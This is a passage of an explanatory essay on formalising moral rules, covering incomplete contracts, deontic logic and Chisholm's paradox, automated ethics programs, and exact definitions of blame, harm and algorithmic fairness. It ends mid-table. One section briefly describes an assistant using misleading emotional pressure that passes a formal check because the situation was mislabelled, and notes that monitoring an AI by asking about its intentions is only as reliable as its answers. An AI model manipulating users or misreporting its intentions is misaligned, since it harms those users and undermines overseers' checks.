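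Other gaps are deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or they may leave the question to a judge who will have better information. Suppose Ana and Ben can think of 20 things that might go wrong next season, each with a 5% chance, and that settling each one takes an hour. Settling them all now would take 20 hours. If they agree only that each will do "a reasonable share of the work", they can expect to spend about one hour settling whatever problems arise. They also avoid deciding now whether a better stove entitles someone to more money, which they might never agree on.

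A contract can even work better when it omits something the parties could easily specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers' pay. A school can measure test scores precisely, but if it bases pay on them, teachers will spend more time preparing students for tests and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may produce better teaching because it doesn't depend on test scores.

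Incomplete agreements work only if something fills the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in her way, she will walk around it, because she knows that her employer or a court would hold her responsible for breaking it, or that she would blame herself. A robot that gets a reward only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Adding the rule "never break a vase" would not be enough, because breaking it might be justified if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but not if the vase is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing out a community's norms in full is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and that designers should instead build systems that can find out what the surrounding norms require.

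A loose term has drawbacks too. Ana and Ben may each interpret "reasonable" in their own favour, and if one of them has more power, that person's interpretation may prevail. The term also brings back the problem of excuses, since "I did what was reasonable" is easy to say and hard to check. Loose terms work best between people who trust each other or accept the same judge.

### An inference about formalisation

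The research on excuses, laws and contracts suggests that rules about property, queues and turns should be easier to formalise than the duties of friends, though none of these researchers tested this inference. If some rules survived because strangers could check whether people had kept them, those rules must depend on facts that strangers can see, such as whose day it is to clean or who struck the animal first. Such facts are comparatively easy to describe in a formal language, whereas the duties of friends rely on knowing each other well. One could test the inference by asking members of a community to apply their own rules separately to the same cases. They should agree more often about the rules they use with strangers.

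If this is right, early success in formalising rules about property and turn-taking could be misleading, because people had already made those rules checkable. Progress with kindness or loyalty would probably be slower. Even a checkable rule can have open texture, meaning that it doesn't clearly settle every new case. Hunters would face this problem if someone spotted the animal with a drone.

Making a loose concept exact may also have drawbacks. If Ana and Ben replace "a reasonable share of the work" with "at least 40% of the hours", they will detect breaches more easily. But one of them could now meet the requirement by working slowly, and missing hours through an illness that both would have accepted as an excuse becomes a breach unless they add an exception. They might also fail to agree on a percentage. An exact replacement can therefore meet Carnap's test of similarity in most cases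 and still serve the concept's practical purpose less well.

This drawback arises only if people start to live by the exact version. An economist who models what Ana and Ben regard as reasonable does not change their agreement. A formal version can also keep some of the looseness, for instance by stating who decides unclear cases, or by using probabilities, as in the proposal that people represent agreements as probabilistic programs. The looseness of some concepts may not be useful at all. People may never have needed to make them precise, or those with the power to interpret them may have preferred them vague. To show that a particular concept's looseness is useful, one would need evidence that people cooperate less well, or reach fewer agreements, once they adopt a more precise version.

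## Can moral rules be written in logic?

Most logical systems for moral rules build on deontic logic, the logic of "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made it a branch of modern symbolic logic in 1951.

### The standard system

Deontic logic adds one symbol to ordinary logic. If p stands for "Ben pays half the rent", Op means that it is obligatory that he pays. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (O¬p, where ¬ means "not"), and permitted if it isn't forbidden (¬O¬p). The standard system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, has three principles of its own:

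| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is too, so is its second part | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) |
| Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden | Op → ¬O¬p |
| Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory | If p is a theorem, so is Op |

The arrow means "if … then", and logicians count such a statement as true unless its first part is true and its second part false. One can picture the system as all the ways the world might go, with the acceptable ones marked. Something is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable one.

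This picture has odd results. Suppose you ought to post a letter. Then you post it in every acceptable world, so in every acceptable world you post it or burn it. The system therefore implies that you ought to post it or burn it, which you could apparently do by burning it. Some defenders reply that the conclusion is true but misleading, because nobody who knew you had to post the letter would say something so much weaker.

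Some philosophers doubted that norms could have a logic, because logic concerns what must be true if other things are true, and an order is neither true nor false. A common reply is that issuing a norm differs from reporting one. An official who says "You may park here for one hour" may be giving permission, while a passer-by who uses the same words is describing an existing rule and could be mistaken. On this view, we can use deontic logic to work out what a set of norms requires without settling whether the norms are right.

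### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the standard system cannot handle duties that arise when someone fails in another duty. His example has four sentences, shown here with their most natural translations:

| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | Og |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O(g → t) |
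| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O¬t |
| He doesn't go | ¬g |

These sentences describe an ordinary situation, and none of them seems to follow from the others. But Og and O(g → t) together imply Ot, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. He doesn't go, and together with the rule for that case, this implies O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. Ot and O¬t cannot both be true in this system, so the four sentences are inconsistent.

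The two conditional sentences have different forms in this translation. Making them match removes the contradiction but also makes one of the four sentences redundant. The rule about staying silent could be written as O(¬g → ¬t), but this already follows from Og. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is true in all of them because its first part is false. For the same reason, Og also implies O(¬g → t), which says it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he tells them he is coming. Alternatively, the rule about telling could be written as g → Ot, but this follows from the fact that he doesn't go.

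This puzzle matters because such duties are common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that they come up whenever people discuss apology, compensation or punishment. The leading-eight norms contain one too, since a person in bad standing should recover their own reputation by helping someone in good standing.

Dropping the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden does not solve the problem. If you ought to apologise and ought not to, the remaining rules still imply that you ought to both apologise and not apologise. Everything follows from a contradiction, so everything becomes obligatory. Duties can also combine strangely when they don't contradict each other. If you ought to keep a promise, and ought to apologise because you are going to break it, the rules imply that you ought to keep it and apologise for breaking it.

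### Conditional obligations

Logicians now widely agree that rules like the one about staying silent need a new kind of formula. One proposal is O(q | p), which means that q ought to be true given p. In a common version, the formula is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Suppose it is best if Jones goes and tells his neighbours, next best if he goes without telling them, worse if he stays at home and says nothing, and worst if he stays at home after saying he would come. Then he ought to go. Given that he goes, he ought to tell them, and given that he stays at home, he ought to say nothing. The four sentences are now consistent, and none follows from the rest, because a different ranking could make any one of the three duties false while the other two remain true.

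It is less clear what Jones should do now. In the best world he tells his neighbours he is coming, so this system implies that he ought to tell them, although he is going to stay at home. If he does, they will wait for help that never arrives. We could avoid this by letting the fact that he won't go imply that he ought to say nothing. But the same inference would apply to the rule "if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* discusses. If Doe is going to kill her, he would then have a duty to kill her gently, although he could refrain from killing her.

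One compromise allows the inference only when nobody can change the fact, so Jones ought to say nothing once it is too late for him to go. In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguished between ideal and actual obligations. Ideally, you ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but once you have firmly decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two obligations should guide you. It suggests that there is one kind of obligation, but that different obligations apply at different times.

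Timing cannot explain every case, though. A neighbourhood might have rules that there should be no dogs, that there should be no warning signs if there are no dogs, and that there should be signs if there are. If someone has a dog, the puzzle returns even though everything happens at the same time. Part of the disagreement seems to be moral. Logicians have to decide whether a person's own intention to do wrong can change what that person ought to do, and the rules of inference they choose will reflect their answer.

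### Reasons that stronger reasons defeat

Duties can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and your child starts choking. The philosopher John Horty treats such duties as default rules, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them, and develops this approach most fully in a 2012 book. Here, the rule "if your child is choking, take them to hospital" is stronger than the rule "if you promised to go to lunch, go".

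A default counts in a situation if its condition is met, its conclusion doesn't contradict anything already accepted, and no stronger default whose condition is also met supports the opposite. A set of defaults is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that count once you accept that set, and what you ought to do follows from a stable set. Here the only stable set contains the hospital rule. If your child recovers before you leave, that rule's condition no longer holds and you ought to go to lunch after all. Nobody has to write "unless your child is choking" into the rule about promises. The drawback is that learning a new fact can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

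If you have made two equally strong promises and can keep only one, there are two stable sets, each containing one promise. Horty says this can be read to mean either that you have two obligations you cannot both meet, or that you only have to keep one promise or the other. He also allows one rule to cancel another completely, so that a promise made at gunpoint gives you no reason to keep it.

Default rules also give sensible advice in Chisholm's case. If we leave open what Jones will do, he ought to go and to tell his neighbours. If we add that he stays at home, he ought not to tell them. But the rule that he should go then contradicts the fact that he stays at home and no longer applies, so the theory no longer implies that he is doing anything wrong. Someone also has to specify which reasons are stronger. Horty lets further default rules settle some of these priorities, but someone has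 to supply those rules too.

### A principle derived from agreed cases

Moral rules could come from expert agreement about particular cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that turns such cases into a principle. In one example, ethicists consider whether a car should take control from its driver. They choose the relevant duties, such as preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. They then score how well each action meets each duty and say which action is better.

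In one case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. Leaving her in control is 2 points better for autonomy and no different otherwise, so it is preferable. In another, she drifts in and out of her lane for no apparent reason. Taking control is 2 points better for staying in lane and 2 points worse for autonomy, and the ethicists prefer it. The program begins with a principle that ranks every action above every other, then tightens it until, in every case, it ranks the better action above the worse one and never the worse above the better. After these two cases, the principle ranks one action above another if it is at least 1 point better for staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 point worse for either staying in lane or autonomy.

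Two more cases add duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm. An action now also qualifies if it is at least 1 point better for preventing collisions. The earlier condition, that an action be no more than 1 point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy, now also requires it to be no more than 3 points worse on preventing harm. This principle fits all four cases but fails badly on another of the Andersons' examples, in which the driver is about to hit a pedestrian and hasn't braked. The principle favours leaving her in control, because the Andersons score that as 2 points better for autonomy and 2 points worse for preventing harm. Adding this case would correct the mistake. The Andersons rightly call the program's answers to untested cases provisional.

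Later results were better, with ethicists agreeing with the system's judgments on 123 of 140 test questions, or about 88%. All the moral content still comes from people, who supply the duties, scores and verdicts. The program finds a general rule that fits them and detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicists must change a verdict, name another relevant feature or use a finer scale. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, so they would probably not let one divide Ana and Ben's jam money.

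### The doctrine of double effect

Another approach starts from a principle philosophers have already worked out. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine in a logic with symbols for what someone knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action passes if it isn't forbidden, if its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount, if the agent intends a good effect and no bad ones, and if no bad effect is a means to a good one.

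They ran the program on two cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing that person in front of it. Each case took just under 40 formulas to describe, and no single step took much more than a second. The program allowed switching but rejected pushing, which failed only the condition about means.

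Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied the values by hand, counting each death as −1 and setting the threshold at 0.5. They also included a premise that the agent ought to save the two people, and the program derived the agent's intentions from it. A further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would want if things were different, so they left it out.

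To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. Switching still saves the two if we delete the person on the other track, but nothing stops the trolley if we delete the person who could be pushed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition "far from perfect", and it seems to fail in a standard medical example of double effect. A doctor gives a dying patient morphine that relieves her pain but also shortens her life. Both effects involve the patient, so deleting every statement about her also removes the pain relief, and the program would classify her death as a means.

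The logic is flexible. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) note in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that researchers have also used it to model weakness of will and virtue ethics.

### Kant's universal law test

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries to derive moral verdicts without building in rules against particular acts. Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Olson follows the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard in interpreting Kant's principle to mean that a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted that way.

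In the main example, Karli wants to get money for travel by falsely promising Jan that she will repay it. Olson supplies three facts: someone else wants travel money too, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise.
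2. Someone else wants travel money, so that world contains false promises.
3. Nobody there believes promises to repay, so Karli's promise would not get her the money.
4. By acting on her maxim, Karli also wills that her promise does get her the money.
5. These contradict each other, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

Olson gives similar written proofs against murdering a rival to get a job and against refusing ever to help others so as to have more leisure. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life passes the test, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did this. Olson credits earlier work by Lavanya Singh, who tested a different version of Kant's formula in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs.

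The conclusions depend heavily on the background facts, and some of these are too strong. If people believe promises only when nobody makes false ones, then a single liar makes every promise unbelievable. It seems to follow that even an honest promise to repay is impermissible, since it could not achieve its purpose. Olson notes that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic will need words like "few" and "most" to express this. The formula for the duty to help is also strange, because read literally it requires Karli to help someone for the purpose of having leisure time.

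Someone must also describe the maxim properly. Olson points out that "I will destroy a collection of cells" is a true description of murdering Jan, and it might pass the test. Choosing the right description probably requires moral judgment, so the logic reduces the moral judgment people must supply but doesn't eliminate it.

### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose checking an AI system's actions against explicit ethical properties during development, and using the results to train it. So far they have built a small demonstrator in C. Each property has a yes-or-no test and a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To choose between two actions, the program counts how many properties each one breaks at the highest priority and picks the action that breaks fewer, moving to the next priority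 only if they tie. Some properties can be strict, as in the example, where the program rejects a discriminatory action whenever a non-discriminatory one is available.

Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life and lying would not, so the program chooses the lie. As in Horty's theory, nobody has to write an exception into the rule against lying. The program can report that the lie still violates truthfulness. If two actions violate the same properties, it reports that it cannot decide between them.

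Drechsler and Plump chose the properties and priorities themselves and do not claim they are universally correct. A yes-or-no test can also leave out important differences, such as how many people an action endangers. Suppose telling the truth would endanger a thousand people and lying would endanger one. Both actions fail the test for protecting life, so if they also tie on serious harm, the program compares them on truthfulness and ranks telling the truth higher. Adding a property that accounts for numbers would fix this, but someone would have to realise it was missing.

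### Writing formulas and choosing predicates

Drechsler and Plump suggest that language models could translate written policies into formal properties. Other software would check the results for errors, contradictions and redundancy, and human experts would approve them. They have not tested this idea, so their proposal isn't yet evidence that language models can translate policies well.

Writing a formula is often easy. In Drechsler and Plump's proposed notation, the property for protecting life is "never endanger_human_life". The hard part is deciding which situations count as endangering a life, and no check on the formula can settle that. They give the example of an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure. If the description given to the program labels the message non-manipulative, the program will apply its rules correctly and still approve the message.

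Moral rules aren't always easy to translate into logic, because a formula can be grammatical and consistent with the other rules without meaning what the original sentence meant. A translator using standard deontic logic might render "if you break your promise, you ought to apologise" as O(¬k → a), where k means that you keep the promise and a that you apologise. This formula follows from O(k), the duty to keep the promise, so a check for redundancy would flag it, and someone might then delete the duty to apologise.

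On balance, choosing predicates such as "harms" or "manipulates" looks like the greater difficulty. In the systems described here, most of the doubtful results came from how someone had scored, described or classified a situation, and the inferences were sound. To test this more directly, researchers could give language models and logicians the same policy and a fixed list of predicates, compare their formulas, and then ask both to apply the predicates to new situations. If predicates are the main problem, the formulas should agree much more often than the classifications.

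### What logic adds

Even when people supply all the moral judgments, they can use logic to work out what those judgments imply. They may find that two verdicts they accept conflict, or that a rule has a consequence nobody wanted. They can also use logic to give reasons for a decision. Anderson and Anderson can trace a choice to the clause that produced it and to the cases behind that clause, so someone who disagrees knows what to challenge.

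A third use is checking another system's conduct. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord designed their version of double effect so that it could be added to an existing AI system, but the check requires knowing what that system intends. If only the system's actions can be observed, one could ask it about its intentions, but the check would then be only as reliable as its answers. Proof by computer is also limited, because no procedure can determine, for every set of formulas in first-order logic, whether a given conclusion follows. Even if a rule is exact, a computer may therefore never establish whether it has a particular consequence, although people who verify software face the same limit and still get useful results.

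All of this assumes that someone can describe the situation in the terms the rules use. Roommates can usually do this without much argument when the rule is about whose day it is to clean the kitchen. But with a rule against cruelty or manipulation, most of the moral disagreement may be about whether an act counts as cruel or manipulative, which has to be settled before any inference begins.

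## Can a vague moral concept be given an exact definition?

Researchers have proposed exact definitions of some concepts that moral rules rely on, including blame, harm and fairness in prediction. Each definition is an explication in Carnap's sense, so we can judge it by how similar it is to the ordinary concept, how exact it is and how fruitful it is.

### Blame

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines how much someone is to blame for a bad outcome. The definition uses a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others, to work out what would have happened if the person had acted differently. It also takes into account the probability of each outcome and the burden of each action on the person who takes it.

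Suppose Ana notices that a shelf holding Ben's jars is loose. She has three options:

| | Chance that the jars break | Cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the shelf | 50% | 0 |
| Fix the shelf | 10% | 2 |
| Close the stall for the day | 0% | 8 |

Suppose a stallholder leaves a shelf unfixed. Fixing it would have lowered the chance of breakage by 0.4 at an extra cost of 2, and closing the stall would have lowered it by 0.5 at an extra cost of 8. Her blame for not taking an option is the reduction in the chance of breakage multiplied by (N − extra cost)/N, where N is greater than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the extra cost reduces her blame. Her overall degree of blame is the highest result for any option. If N = 10, the results are 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32 for fixing the shelf and 0.5 × 2/10 = 0.10 for closing the stall, so her degree of blame is 0.32. If N = 100, the results are 0.39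 and 0.46, so her degree of blame is 0.46, for not closing the stall.

A definition of blame has to allow for what a person would have had to sacrifice, since we don't usually blame a man for letting someone die if he could have prevented it only by giving up his own life. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction in blame "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. As the example shows, N can change both how much Ana is to blame and what she should have done instead.

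Choosing the probabilities also requires judgment. If Ana was sure that the shelf was safe, she is not to blame at all when judged by her own probabilities. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not want to excuse a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely, or a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. In such cases they would use the probabilities that the person should have had. That requires deciding whether the person was negligent, which is already a large part of deciding whether to blame them.

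The definition matches ordinary blame fairly well in simple cases, but less well when the outcome would have happened anyway. In an example based on one by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a man named Black would have tried to persuade Jones to shoot Smith. Suppose Jones knew this and thought Black had a 90% chance of succeeding. Not poisoning Smith would have lowered the chance of his death by only 10 percentage points, so Jones's degree of blame is at most 0.1. If Black was certain to succeed, it is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and compare it to voting for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. It seems much less reasonable for a murder. They could reply that moral responsibility also depends on causing the death and intending it, and that Jones did both. But then "blameworthiness" means something narrower in their theory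 than in ordinary speech.

Groups raise a similar problem. If each of many fishermen expects the others to overfish, holding back alone would do little to save the stock, so each has a low degree of blame. Together they could have saved it, so the group is almost fully to blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reviews later work that extends the definition to groups.

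Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention. Roughly, you intend an outcome if you would have had no reason to act were it going to happen anyway. Someone who diverts a trolley away from five people doesn't intend to kill the man on the side track, because they would still have diverted it if he were going to die anyway. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the agent intends only to hit him, but if one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. The verdict therefore depends on how the modeller describes the situation, as it did for the program that checks the doctrine of double effect.

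### Harm

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines the amount of harm as how much worse off the person is, if at all, than they would have been under a chosen default action.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of those killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody. Doctors prefer the first treatment, and a definition of harm based only on survival rates could not explain why.

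Defining harm by a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened gives the wrong answer in two well-known kinds of case. The first is pre-emption. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, the comparison implies that Alice did not harm Bob, because he would have lost the clubs anyway. The second is failing to benefit someone. If Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them, the comparison implies that she harmed him, because he would have been better off with them.

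Richens and colleagues solve the first problem by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which was nothing, so Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't taken them. They solve the second by making "Alice keeps the clubs" the default.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. In this theory, an act can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, provided that the outcome would have been different if the agent had acted differently while certain other facts stayed as they actually were.

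| | Simple comparison | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice steals clubs that Eve was about to steal | No harm | Harm, if Eve's behaviour stays fixed | Harm, if the default is that Bob has his clubs |
| Alice keeps clubs she might have given Bob | Harm | No harm, if the default action is to keep them | No harm, if the default is that Bob has none |

Both definitions give the expected answers, but only with the right default. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she does harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. An American waiter depends on tips and almost always gets them, so a customer who leaves nothing harms him, but leaving nothing is harmless where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and see this as an advantage. Two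 people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain, for example, can state their disagreement as one about the default. This makes the dispute clearer, but what people can expect from each other is largely a matter of norms, so the definition cannot replace the norms it was supposed to make exact.

The definitions disagree in other cases. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in view of two enemy snipers. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have saved him. The definition of Beckers and colleagues therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

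Richens and colleagues avoid this result by letting the snipers' behaviour change, although they held Eve's fixed. Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose whose behaviour to hold fixed lets people tailor the results. Another pair of cases suggests that some such freedom is unavoidable. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead so that Eve cannot torture him to death. Many people think Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second, yet the two cases have the same causal structure and the same ranking of outcomes. If both judgments are right, no formula that uses only this information can give the correct answer in both cases. Richens and colleagues conclude that "harm" is ambiguous between the direct effect of an act and its overall effect.

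An exact definition can also have consequences that nobody expected. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, consider a hypothetical choice between three ways of managing tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
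| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to a treatment that helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which are 3.5 for all three options. This prevents such cycles, but it also removes the difference between the two treatments that Richens and colleagues wanted to distinguish, since their average outcomes are the same too. A better solution may be to measure every treatment against a single default, such as no treatment. Each treatment then has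 one figure for harm, so treatments can be ranked by harm without a cycle.

These definitions have been more useful than the definition of blame. Richens and colleagues used theirs to find drug doses that were much less harmful than those the standard method would choose, and no less effective. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a similar definition to limit how often a computer's advice leads experts to make mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Both applications have an obvious default (no treatment or no advice), but there often isn't one when people disagree about what they owe each other.

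### Fairness in prediction

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The program's developer replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, and simple arithmetic shows how.

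Suppose a test screens two groups of 100 people for a condition. In each group, 80% of the people it flags have the condition, and it misses 20% of those who have it.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| People without the condition | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Healthy people in the first group are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If p is the share of a group that has the condition (its base rate), V is the share of flagged people who have it, and M is the share of cases missed, then

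share of non-cases wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M).

For the first group this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for the second it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If V and M are the same in both groups but p differs, the share wrongly flagged must differ too, unless it is zero. We could make it 20% in both groups by wrongly flagging 16 people in the second group instead of 4, but then only half of those flagged in that group would have the condition, compared with 80% in the first. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal V and M, these base rates would make Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend.

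*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. It considers three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 in each group turn out to be cases. Cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-cases. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If cases average a and non-cases average b, then p = pa + (1 − p)b, or p(1 − a + b) = b. This holds for two different values of p only if b = 0 and a = 1, which means that the scores are perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The paper also proves that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these is approximately true.

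Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, go further and prove that no finite list of such criteria can guarantee fairness. Each criterion compares an average between the groups, and any finite number of averages can match while the groups still differ in another respect. The proof counts any remaining difference between the groups' data as a possible source of unfairness. This is a very demanding standard, because two groups might differ in ways that are irrelevant to the decision.

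Other researchers have tried to remove the conflict. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that two of the criteria become compatible when modified by matching, a statistical method for comparing similar people across groups. Someone then has to decide which similarities matter. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to the algorithm. The criteria can then be met together, but only if people in different groups receive different rewards or penalties for the same classification, which many would also call unfair.

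### Was "fair" several concepts?

The conflicting criteria for fairness might all be requirements of one concept, even if we can't always satisfy them together, so the conflict doesn't prove that "fair" has several meanings. Someone whose two friends have quarrelled may be unable to be loyal to both, but we wouldn't conclude from this that "loyal" has two meanings.

Alternatively, most of them may not be requirements at all. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven such criteria and argues that none except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness. In a simplified version of his argument, forty people each have a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it, and we divide them at random between two rooms. In Room A, ten coins have a 90% chance of heads and ten have a 10% chance. In Room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance.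 We predict heads whenever the printed chance is above 50%. On average, ten people in each room toss heads and ten toss tails. Of those who toss tails, we wrongly predict heads for 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B. No prediction method could do better, and it would be strange to say that we treated anyone unfairly because of their room.

The example makes a good case that unequal error rates are not always unfair. It applies less clearly to courts, because a coin's label gives its true chance of heads, whereas a risk score is an estimate based on other people's records, which may be less reliable for one group than for another. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one paper argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most machine learning systems now in use.

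Calibration has problems too. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that people belong to many groups at once. Suppose 50 men and 50 women all have a score of 30%, and 15 of each reoffend, so the score is calibrated by sex. If 12 of the 25 younger people and 3 of the 25 older people of each sex reoffend, the same score means a 48% risk for the young and 12% for the old. The choice of outcome also matters. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) notes that COMPAS counts someone as reoffending if they are arrested again within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a score calibrated for arrests will exaggerate how often that group offends.

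The criteria correspond to different complaints, which is better evidence that there are several concepts of fairness. A man who was wrongly labelled high-risk may object that this happens more often to innocent people in his group. A judge who reads the label needs it to mean the same for every defendant. Both complaints are about fairness, and meeting one doesn't meet the other. It therefore seems sensible to give "fair" more than one exact definition, as Carnap's method allows. *Measurement and Fairness* recommends stating which understanding of fairness one is measuring. These exact definitions have produced many theorems, but each covers only a small part of the ordinary concept. We can't use any of them to decide whether courts should use risk scores at all.

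### Leaving borderline cases borderline

A formal system can also represent vagueness instead of removing it. Suppose Ben worked four hours and we judge fairness only by hours worked. An equal split is clearly fair if Ana worked up to one hour more than Ben, clearly unfair if she worked at least three hours more, and borderline if the difference is in between.

Fuzzy logic, which grew out of work by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh in 1965, uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "An equal split is fair" could be fully true up to one extra hour and then become steadily less true, reaching 0.5 at two hours and 0 at three. This deals with the puzzle that one more minute never seems to make a fair split unfair. Each extra minute lowers the degree of truth by only 1/120, but 120 of them take the statement from fully true to fully false.

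Supervaluation, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in 1975, tests a sentence against every acceptable way of making the concept exact. Here, each way sets a cut-off between one and three extra hours. A sentence is true if it is true on every cut-off, false if false on every cut-off, and otherwise neither. At two extra hours, it is neither true nor false that an equal split is fair.

A third method gives each possible cut-off a probability. If all cut-offs between one and three hours are equally likely, an equal split has a 50% chance of being fair at two extra hours and a 25% chance at two and a half. The methods differ most over compound sentences:

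| | Degrees of truth | Sharpenings | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
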